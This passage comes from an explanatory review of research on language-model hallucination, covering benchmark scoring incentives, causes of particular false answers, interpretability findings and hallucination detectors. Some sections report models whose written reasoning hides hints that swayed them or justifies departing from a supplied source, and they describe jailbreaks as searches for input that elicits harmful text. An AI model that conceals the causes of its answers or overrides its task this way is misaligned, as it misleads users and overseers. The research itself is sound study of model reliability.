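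Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten influential tests, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" could be marked as unhelpful and score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6. Developers use scores like these to choose training data, methods and finished models, so the scores affect models well before anyone publishes the scores.

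In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and other researchers at OpenAI doubt that more hallucination tests will help much, because a model that guesses less does worse on nearly every other test. They contrast false answers with a model's habit of opening replies with "Certainly", which one dedicated test can fix because dropping the word doesn't affect other scores.

The classic remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. With a penalty of 3, a guess that is 60% likely to be right scores an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. Guessing is better than abstaining only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

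No single penalty for errors suits every purpose, because a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. The model can then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

### An experiment with the scoring rule stated

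To test the idea, the researchers asked whether different scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and if not, it abstains. They tried this on the SimpleQA questions with four leading models of the time, first without mentioning any scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores, so rounding may put them off by a point:

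| Model | Right, without the check | Wrong, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For three of the four models, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers. It also removed some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four.

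The researchers then added the scoring rule to the questions. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. It also helped with stated penalties of 3 and 9. With no penalty, the researchers instructed the models never to abstain, so they replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. That raised accuracy by a point or two, but the gain comes from having two attempts and isn't evidence about abstention.

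Subtracting points for errors was enough to make the check look worthwhile, even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty. With an unstated penalty of 1, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rule had a separate benefit, because the models adjusted to it. Without any check, Grok 4's score under a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt mentioned the penalty. When told that errors carried no penalty, Claude Opus 4.5 guessed more, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%.

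However, the models didn't adjust enough and were still overconfident when the prompt stated the penalty for a mistake. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### How much prevention helps

Kalai and colleagues list web search, consistency checks and training on human feedback as methods that reduce false answers. With search, a model can read a fact instead of recalling it, so it doesn't have to guess at something its training data mentioned once or never. But it may still misread a page or rely on an inaccurate one. Some facts would be unavailable even with perfect search, such as a birthday that nobody has published, and accuracy scoring would still reward guessing.

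*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the effect of human feedback on hallucination as still debated. People can mark an answer as wrong only if they notice the error, and Karpowicz points out that they tend to prefer a complete story.

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and reward it when that confidence matches how often it is right. One suitable penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is right 60% of the time then has an average penalty of 0.24 if it states 60% confidence and 0.40 if it states 100%. The average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the model's actual chance of being right, whereas accuracy scoring ignores confidence.

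Kalai and colleagues note that a model that is always wrong is perfectly calibrated if it always states 0% confidence, and a model that is always right is badly calibrated if it does the same. Stated confidence helps only if readers pay attention to it or the software withholds doubtful answers. In their mid-2025 review, most models had a calibration error above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions.

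Training a model to abstain can remove a large share of its false answers. The clearest case in the Nature paper is GPT-5-mini, which abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions, although it also differs from o4-mini in other ways. More than half of the answers it did give were wrong, so it was still often guessing instead of abstaining.

A model can abstain more often without becoming less accurate. In September 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra as its leading model. On a test by Artificial Analysis (2026), the rate of guessing wrongly instead of abstaining fell from 92% to 51% between the two models, while accuracy rose by four percentage points.

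### False answers in late 2026

That test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in its current version, asks factual questions on business, law, health, software and other subjects. It reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly:

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The measure ignores correct answers. Suppose one model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 9. Its rate is 57%, because it got 12 wrong out of the 21 it didn't answer correctly. Another model answers only 20 of the same questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 68, for a rate of 15%. Both models give the same number of false answers, but the one with the worse rate gives almost four times as many correct ones.

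The first set of figures roughly matches Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest accuracy on the test in late 2026, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it must have got about 12% of the questions wrong. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra was the second most accurate model, while LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%.

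A model can have a low rate and still know a lot, though. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at its release in October, up from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). At that rate, a model gives at most 11 wrong answers per hundred questions however much it knows, so Carbon gave slightly fewer false answers than Fable 5.2. Carbon also knew a lot, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that it had the best overall score on AA-Omniscience at the time.

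The rate can also understate progress. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43 on the earlier version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis. These figures imply that it answered 24% of the questions wrong, which gives a rate of about 73%. Fable 5.2 halved the share of wrong answers, but its rate fell by only about a fifth because it also answered more questions correctly, which left fewer to get wrong. The real improvement was probably larger, since the October update removed questions that had become too easy. Because of that update, the rise from GPT-6 Astra's 51% in September to GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% in November doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

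Developers' own figures can look very different. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours, as Fortune (2026) found from archived copies. The same edit lowered the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to give its best estimate of the model's performance. Neither version is comparable with the 51% and 92% that Artificial Analysis measured for the same two models, and readers can't tell whether 2% is better than 51% unless "hallucination rate" is defined.

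### Doubts about the incentive explanation

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) describes OpenAI's theory as one in which hallucination is an accidental result of reward design. The paper rejects this theory and attributes hallucination to the architecture of language models. On this view, a system that generates text from patterns in other text will produce falsehoods whatever its developers reward, so changing the scoring does not address the cause.

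This leaves out half of the theory, since Theorem 1 traces the origin of false statements to pretraining, before anyone tests the model. Kalai and colleagues also accept that some errors, such as miscounted letters, come from how a model represents text. But if architecture alone determined how often models make false statements, models with the same general design shouldn't differ as much as they do. Developers can evidently change how often a model guesses, since GPT-5-mini and o4-mini came from the same company within months of each other and one gave wrong answers almost four times as often as the other.

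The overconfidence in the SimpleQA experiment is a better reason for doubt. The prompt gave all four models a clear incentive to abstain, and they still guessed too often. Kalai and colleagues could reply that years of accuracy scoring had trained the models to guess, and that a sentence in a prompt can't undo that. Or the models may not have been able to tell well enough which of their answers were wrong. Better incentives would then lead them to abstain more, but not always on the right questions. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the researchers changed only the scoring of finished models, not their training. Training two copies of a model, one with penalties for errors and one without, would be a fairer test.

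The claim about leaderboards also rests on indirect evidence. Kalai and colleagues showed that popular tests reward guessing and that their safeguard would lower a model's accuracy, but not that any developer had rejected a safeguard for that reason. Google released Gemini 4 Argon with a rate of 4% while accuracy scoring was still the norm, so developers can resist the pressure.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so even a model that follows stated thresholds perfectly might have to estimate how much an error would matter to someone who asks about a drug dose or a film. Incentives do not explain why a model sometimes gets wrong a question that it can answer correctly in other circumstances, a subject covered in "Why a particular false answer is hard to explain".

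## Why a particular false answer is hard to explain

A theory of training can predict that a model will get about one birthday in five wrong, but it can't explain why the model gave a particular wrong date for a particular person. Similarly, epidemiologists know how much smoking raises the rate of lung cancer, but often can't tell whether a given smoker would have developed it without smoking. To explain a single false answer, we have to identify a cause without which the model would have answered differently.

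A language model samples its output, so removing a cause of a false answer usually changes only the probability of that answer. Suppose a model names the wrong person 60% of the time, but only 10% of the time after someone deletes one phrase from the question. That phrase seems to account for most of the error. But deleting any phrase might disturb the answer, so a fair test also deletes an unrelated phrase for comparison. And if either of two phrases is enough to produce the error, deleting just one changes nothing.

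### Four types of error

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, sort false answers into four types. They picture a question as activating associations that the model learned in pretraining, which they call keys, and each key leads to an answer. The probability of answer *y* to question *x* is then a sum over the keys *k*:

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*k* | *x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *k*)

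The model can give too much weight to the wrong key, or the right key can lead to a wrong answer.

| Type | What goes wrong | What might have changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The right key makes the right and wrong answers about equally likely | Supplying the fact |
| Wrong knowledge | The right key leads to a wrong answer | Correcting what the model learned |
| Distraction by context | The right key leads to the right answer, but a wrong key outweighs it | Removing the distracting words |
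| Unstable inference | Several keys are about equally likely, so small changes decide the answer | Sampling again |

If the training data never mentions a person's birthday, a false answer about it would be an error of missing knowledge. But you can't tell an error's type from the wording of the answer, so Tong and colleagues sampled the model's answers repeatedly and separately tested whether it had the relevant knowledge. Wrong knowledge accounted for 47.6% of errors on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only 8.6% on DROP, which asks about a supplied passage. Distraction accounted for 11.2% on TriviaQA and 57.0% on DROP. These shares are rough, because the sorting rules differed between tests and each error got only one label even if it had several causes.

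### Competing associations

In one example, a model had to identify which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that although the record label fits both men, the model may associate it much more strongly with Clapton.

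They express this competition as odds:

*P*(right)/*P*(wrong) ∝ π(*k*<sub>right</sub>)/π(*k*<sub>wrong</sub>) × *P*(*x* | *k*<sub>right</sub>)/*P*(*x* | *k*<sub>wrong</sub>)

Here π(*k*) is how common an association was in the pretraining text, and *P*(*x* | *k*) is how strongly the question's wording goes with that association. If the Clapton association was three times as common as the Stewart one, and the wording fits it twice as well, the odds are 6 to 1 in favour of Clapton, other things being equal. The equation has the form of Bayes' rule, but the link to pretraining frequencies is an assumption.

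The formula has no separate term for the word "not", and a clue that rules someone out can even make the model more likely to name them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a hypothetical example in which a model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, given a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. The model may still answer "Einstein" because the theory is so closely associated with his name.

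Tong and colleagues tested the explanation directly for another error. Llama-3.1-8B gave the wrong answer, Peter Higgs, a higher average log-probability per token than the correct answer, Stephen Hawking. The difference was 0.67, so the tokens in Higgs's name were roughly twice as probable on average. Without the phrase "received an honorary doctorate", Hawking's average was 0.33 higher than Higgs's, a shift of 1.00.

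### What removing a keyword changes

The researchers ran similar tests on 1,066 questions about scientists, 454 of which the model had answered wrongly. They neutralised a keyword, such as the name of an award or university, by replacing the numbers that represent it with the average for all tokens. On the questions the model got wrong, this shifted the gap between the two candidates by 0.453 on average, compared with 0.037 for unrelated words of the same length. On the questions it got right, the shift was 0.500, compared with almost nothing for unrelated words.

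Keywords therefore influence right answers as much as wrong ones, so a phrase's influence alone doesn't show that it caused an error. It also matters which candidate answer the phrase supports and what opposes it. Pairs of keywords that pulled strongly in opposite directions made up 19.3% of all pairs in the questions the model got wrong and 13.7% in those it got right.

The researchers then took 91 errors in which two keywords pulled in opposite directions and had the model answer each question ten times under each condition:

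| Keyword neutralised | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers when unrelated words were neutralised instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 60.9% | – |
| The one supporting the wrong answer | 52.4% | 44.7% | 38.0% |
| The one supporting the right answer | 15.4% | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Both | 25.9% | 70.5% | 27.7% |

Neutralising the misleading keyword raised the share of right answers by 14.5 percentage points, while neutralising unrelated words had no effect. This is good evidence that the keyword helped cause the errors, but it was rarely the whole cause, since the model still gave the wrong answer 44.7% of the time with the keyword neutralised. The model also answered correctly 37.9% of the time with the keyword intact, so the answer a user received depended partly on chance. Because the researchers picked questions with strongly opposed keywords, neutralising a keyword would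 probably have less effect on a typical false answer.

Keywords also interact. Combinations of three or more keywords accounted for about 30% of the total strength of these interactions, so removing words one at a time to test their effect misses part of the explanation. The pattern of responses to these removals can still help detect errors, as "Detecting a false answer from the model's own signals" explains.

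### Where the associations come from

Researchers have to control the training text to test whether frequency in training can create a misleading association. Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people and retrained the last four layers of three small models on 40 sentences about each person. One institution appeared in two of a person's sentences, and another appeared in two to 28. The researchers swapped the two institutions for the other person in the pair.

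The test questions came with biographies of both people. Both biographies mentioned the institution in the question, so it gave no reason to choose either person, and any bias toward one of them had to come from training. When the two institutions had appeared equally often in training, the bias was close to zero, at 0.002 to 0.028 in log-probability per token. When one had appeared 28 times and the other twice, the bias rose to 0.064 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.232 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.564 for Ministral-3-3B.

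The pull tended to grow with frequency in all nine training runs, so frequency can cause this kind of bias. However, the size of the pull varied almost ninefold between models, and a short round of retraining may not work exactly like pretraining. Tracing a real false answer back in the same way would require searching the original training text, which most developers don't publish.

### Errors by models that know the facts

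A model can be wrong even when it has the facts it needs. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, from July 2026, tested this with ScientistQA, a set of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists and adds a fact that rules one of them out. The researchers also asked the model separately about that fact for each scientist.

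With brief reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 23.9% of the questions wrong. In 60.7% of those errors, it gave both underlying facts correctly when asked for each alone. The shares were similar for GPT-5.2 (57.6%) and DeepSeek V3.2 (55.1%) with little or no reasoning. With more reasoning, Claude's error rate fell to 6.2%, and the share of errors in which it gave both facts correctly when asked separately fell to 36.3%.

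With brief reasoning, Claude got 19.0% of the questions wrong when it had both facts right and 39.7% when it didn't, so knowledge still mattered. Some correct answers to the separate questions may have been lucky guesses. But total ignorance explains few of the errors, since the model missed both facts in at most 5.5% of its errors in each of the eight model settings. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, Claude's errors fell from 699 to 5. It could compare two profiles almost perfectly, so the difficulty lay in recalling the right fact while making the choice.

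Claude made errors on 17.4% of the questions when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist and on 34.2% when it wasn't, which contradicts the plausible explanation that models simply prefer the more famous scientist. The researchers suspect that more specific associations, such as those between a person and an award, cause the errors. They couldn't measure associations or training frequencies in these commercial models, so their results are better evidence against ignorance as the cause than for any particular alternative.

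Models can fail in the same way even when the prompt contains all the information they need. For example, many models recommend walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, although the car has to be there. On 500 two-option questions about everyday situations, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

### When a familiar name switches off "can't answer"

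Researchers can also look for causes inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces what determines whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. The researchers built a replacement model that approximates Haiku's computations with 30 million features, which are units that often respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. For each prompt, they mapped which features activated or suppressed which others, then tested the map by changing those features in Haiku itself.

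When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it had no record of him. Researchers found that Haiku has a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks something. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress them, and Haiku answers. The "can't answer" features respond to a lack of information, unlike the refusal direction, which concerns harmful requests. Ferrando (2024) had already found directions that indicate whether a model recognises an entity, such as a person or a film, and could use them to make the model refuse questions about entities it did recognise.

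A half-familiar name can wrongly switch off the model's default of declining to answer. When asked to name a paper written by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave a famous one that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and Haiku eventually declined to answer.

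Removing the cause found in this experiment changed Haiku's answer, but that cause explains only why Haiku answered at all. The researchers attribute Haiku's choice of title to plausible guessing, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is a landmark in that field.

Other interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features made Haiku name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, such as chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes made Haiku produce words like "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also generally had to change features far more than they vary naturally to get an effect. They concluded that they had identified only part of the mechanism.

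Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from their tracing method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. The replacement model, which the method uses as a stand-in for Haiku, leaves some of Haiku's activity unexplained and takes Haiku's attention patterns as given. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a person needed a few hours to understand the result, even for prompts of only tens of words.

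Recognising a name is also weak evidence that a model knows the facts about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Given one famous name and one invented name, a simple measure of how concentrated a model's activations were could tell them apart at least 95% of the time. Yet a strict judge rated the largest model's answers fully correct for only 19 of 42 famous athletes, and the smallest model's for none.

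The Polish models also declined to answer only twice in 2,520 questions about athletes, a third of which concerned invented people. A model's activations can therefore clearly mark a name as unfamiliar without the model declining to answer. The explanation that works for Haiku would fail here, because nothing in these models seems to connect unfamiliarity with declining.

Another approach is to look for individual neurons associated with false answers. *H-Neurons* (2025) identified a small set of them, and a follow-up, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), confirmed that suppressing such a set changes a model's accuracy more than suppressing random neurons does. But the selection method picks a few neurons from larger groups that behave alike, and when it was applied to three collections of questions, no neuron appeared in all three of the resulting sets. Two researchers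 could therefore attribute the same error to different neurons and both be partly right.

### Why asking the model doesn't settle it

When a model is asked why it gave a false answer, it generates an explanation that may not match what the network computed. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. Tracing the computation showed two parallel processes, one that estimated the total and another that worked out the last digit. Claude may have learned to explain addition from people's explanations but learned to add in some other way.

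Some models write out their reasoning before answering, but this reasoning can also omit the real cause of the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) inserted hints into 498 multiple-choice questions, for example by saying that the user favoured a certain answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, Young knew that the hint had caused the change and could check whether the written reasoning acknowledged it. Earlier work had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

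Across 12 open models, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How a model was trained predicted the rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who saw only the answer would usually miss them.

The exact rates depend on how acknowledgements are classified. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In one comparison, agreement between methods on hints about the user's opinion was barely better than chance. Even a 90% acknowledgement rate would be of limited help with an ordinary false answer, because nobody planted the cause and so nobody can check whether the model named it.

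A model's reasoning can also give a respectable reason for departing from the task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026) classified what models wrote when their task was to stay faithful to a supplied source. With one set of sources, 65.1% of a Claude Sonnet model's reasoning texts justified not following the source, for example by calling it misinformation. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful of the three, and its reasoning stuck to the task in 81.3% of cases.

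A better question to ask a model is what change to the input would have changed its answer, because someone can make that change and check the result. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested models this way and found that larger models more often proposed changes that altered their decisions. But one way of prompting them produced smaller edits that matched people's explanations better and changed the decision less often, so a more convincing explanation can be less accurate.

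Training may not easily fix the problem. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models struggled to put into words even the factors they had correctly identified as influential.

### Do false answers and jailbreaks share a mechanism?

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, propose that jailbreaks and false answers have a common cause. They describe a jailbreak as a search for input that makes a chosen harmful text more probable. They attribute false answers to misplaced attention, which they imitate by altering the input until the model attends mainly to one chosen token. Each search reduces a penalty, and the researchers compare the two penalties.

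Two propositions relate the penalties. The first is that the penalties approach the same value as the model concentrates on a single target. The second is that they have similar gradients, meaning that similar small changes to the input reduce them fastest. The setting λ controls how strongly the attention penalty discourages attention to other tokens, and it has to be close to zero for one proposition but large for the other.

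The researchers tested the idea on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two models with about 7 billion parameters that accept images as well as text. With 50 text prompts, both penalties fell over 80 steps of optimisation. This is weak evidence, since an optimiser should reduce whatever penalty it is given. The gradients were more informative, and their cosine similarities were above 0.93 at every λ from 0.1 to 100. But both penalties act through the same attention layers, so some similarity is likely whatever the target. Comparing these gradients with those from a third search, such as one for a harmless sentence, would show how much of the similarity is specific to these two failures.

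The most interesting result is that defences against one failure also reduced the other. Jin and colleagues tried two methods designed to reduce false answers and two designed to stop jailbreaks, with these changes in percentage points:

| Methods designed against | Rise in correct answers | Fall in jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | 16.0 to 26.0 | 40.4 to 51.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 10.6 to 15.2 | 37.0 to 54.4 |

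A shared mechanism would produce this pattern, but so would any method that made the model process its input more carefully. These tests also used images, including visual illusions, while the gradient experiments used none. The results therefore don't show that the similarity in gradients made the defences work, or that a text-only model's error about a birthday has the same cause as a misread picture.

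*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey, argues instead that the two failures are fundamentally different, because false answers are natural errors and jailbreaks are deliberate attacks. But that is a difference in triggers, and different triggers could still act on the same part of a network. *H-Neurons* provides some evidence of this for text. Adjusting the neurons it had linked to false answers affected a broader tendency to comply, which included accepting false premises and following harmful instructions. The follow-up's doubts about whether those neurons are special apply here too.

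A narrower version of the proposal fits the evidence better. In many false answers and all successful jailbreaks, the model answers when it should have declined. In Haiku, unfamiliar names and harmful requests activate different features, but either can lead to a reply that begins with an apology. This is consistent with *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which proposes that different kinds of refusal share a core. Making a model decline more readily could therefore reduce both failures, but it wouldn't help with a ScientistQA error, where the model has learned the facts and should answer.

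## Detecting a false answer from the model's own signals

Tracing the cause of a false answer can take hours, but a warning that an answer is probably false is useful even if nobody can explain the error. A detector gives each answer a score and flags the answer if the score passes a threshold. Some detectors look nothing up and use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, its answers when the question is repeated, or its activations.

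### False alarms and AUROC

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them false, and a detector flags 80% of the false answers and 10% of the true ones. It flags 40 false answers and 95 true ones, so only about 30% of its flags are correct. If half of the answers had been false, the same detector would have flagged 400 false answers and 50 true ones, and 89% of its flags would have been correct. With the same detection rates, a flag is less reliable when the model is more accurate. The detector is still useful in the first case, because only 10 of the 865 answers it doesn't flag are false, or about 1.2%, compared with 5% of all the answers.

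Moving the threshold to catch more false answers also tends to flag more true ones. To compare detectors across all thresholds, researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector gives a random false answer a more suspicious score than a random true one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three false answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two true ones score 0.5 and 0.2, with higher scores being more suspicious. The false answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

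The AUROC doesn't depend on how many answers are false, so it doesn't measure what share of alarms will be right. Detectors with the same AUROC can also differ greatly at low false-alarm rates. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors on Meta's Llama models. One had an AUROC of 0.714 on mathematics problems and caught 16% of the errors at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of correct answers. Another had the same AUROC on long factual texts from a larger model and caught 39% at the same false-alarm rate.

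### Signs of doubt in a single answer

The detectors that need the least computation use probabilities the model already computes. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) measures how uncertain the next token is at each step by its entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each token that could come next and the sum runs over all of them. The entropy is 1 bit if two tokens each have a probability of one half, and about 0.08 bits if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01.

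Companies that sell access to a model usually reveal the probabilities of only the top few tokens, but these are enough to estimate the entropy. In one model the researchers checked, the ten most probable tokens typically held more than 99.99% of the probability. The simple version of the detector averages the entropy over the whole answer. A trained version learns from labelled answers how much weight to give the token at each rank. It also considers the highest values in the answer, because the model may be uncertain at only one point, such as a name it is about to get wrong.

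On trivia questions, the trained version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.86 across four open models, compared with 0.75 to 0.81 for the simple average. On a second set of questions, the trained version dropped to between 0.65 and 0.73, and the simple average to between 0.63 and 0.68. Training only on trivia questions can't fully explain the trained version's drop, because the simple average involves no training and dropped too. Errors on the second set were apparently harder to detect with any measure of uncertainty.

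Another method that takes little compute is to show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and use the probability of the token "True" as the score. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found an average AUROC of 0.698 for a version of this method. A simple entropy score based on the probabilities of whole answers did about as well, at 0.691.

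### Comparing the meanings of several answers

A model can be uncertain about how to word an answer without being uncertain about the fact. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues used a measure called semantic entropy to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

The software samples ten answers to the same question. A language model or a smaller specialised program then sorts them into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

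−Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

Suppose the ten answers have three different meanings, which occur 7, 2 and 1 times. The sum is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.80. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, about 2.30. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, so the measure misses a false answer that the model repeats every time. The standard version weights the answers by their probabilities, but this simpler count works about as well.

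Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.687 for a probe trained on the models' activations. The researchers concluded that arbitrary errors must be common, because a method suited only to them had beaten a probe that could in principle detect other kinds. But the probe may have been weak, and later probes have done much better.

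The grouping step can also separate answers that don't conflict. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The software put these in different groups and raised a false alarm.

Longer texts need more steps, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but checking a single paragraph takes many extra runs of the model.

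Later comparisons have found measures that do better than semantic entropy on the same kind of task. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of reliable questions. Semantic entropy then caught 51% to 57% of the unreliable ones on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, and 76% to 87% on TriviaQA. A score that measures how similar the answers are, instead of sorting them into groups, caught 61% to 68% on CoQA and 85% to 89% on TriviaQA.

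Li and colleagues also combined four such scores. For each score, they computed what share of 1,000 reliable questions looked at least as suspicious as the question being tested. Their method flags the question if one share is very low or several are fairly low. The combination caught 57% to 71% on CoQA and 82% to 91% on TriviaQA. It wasn't always the best method, but it always did better than the worst single score.

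These figures probably overstate how well all the detectors work, because the detectors measure how much the model's answers vary and the labels partly measure the same thing. Li and colleagues counted a question as reliable only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers matched the reference answer, so a question that the model got right 15 times out of 20 counted as a hallucination.

### How faulty scoring flatters detectors

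To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false. Many have used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap designed for summaries, to decide this. It finds the longest sequence of words that the model's answer shares with the reference answer in the same order, and researchers commonly mark the model's answer false if it scores below 0.3.

Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is the city of Paris". Only one of the model's nine words matches, so the score is 0.2 and the rule marks a correct answer as false. If the reference is "The capital is Paris" and the model writes "The capital is Lyon", three of the four words match, so the score is 0.75 and the rule marks a false answer as true.

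*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared this ROUGE-L rule with verdicts from GPT-4o mini, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. On 200 answers, including many on which the two methods disagreed, agreement with human annotators was 0.72 for GPT-4o mini and 0.14 for ROUGE-L.

Some detectors looked far worse under the better scoring. In the most extreme case, the AUROC of perplexity, a measure of how improbable an answer is under the model's own probabilities, fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral 7B on questions from Google searches. This is a 31% drop, though Janiak and colleagues report it as 45.9% because they divide by the lower figure. Semantic entropy was less affected. Its average AUROC over three question sets fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama 3.1 8B.

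Answer length alone was a good detector, because wrong answers tended to be longer. When the prompt included examples of short answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. EigenScore, which uses activations to measure how much the ten answers differ, scored 0.75 and 0.69. It correlated strongly with answer length, at 0.83 and 0.89, so it may have mostly been detecting length.

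Word-overlap scoring makes this problem worse because it penalises long answers whether or not they are true. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers added no information, but it raised the measured AUROC on one set of questions from 0.852 to 0.964.

Refusals may account for part of the link between length and error. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer that" is much longer than a direct answer such as "Paris". A detector that flags such refusals would score well on this test without detecting any false statements.

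### Errors a model makes with certainty

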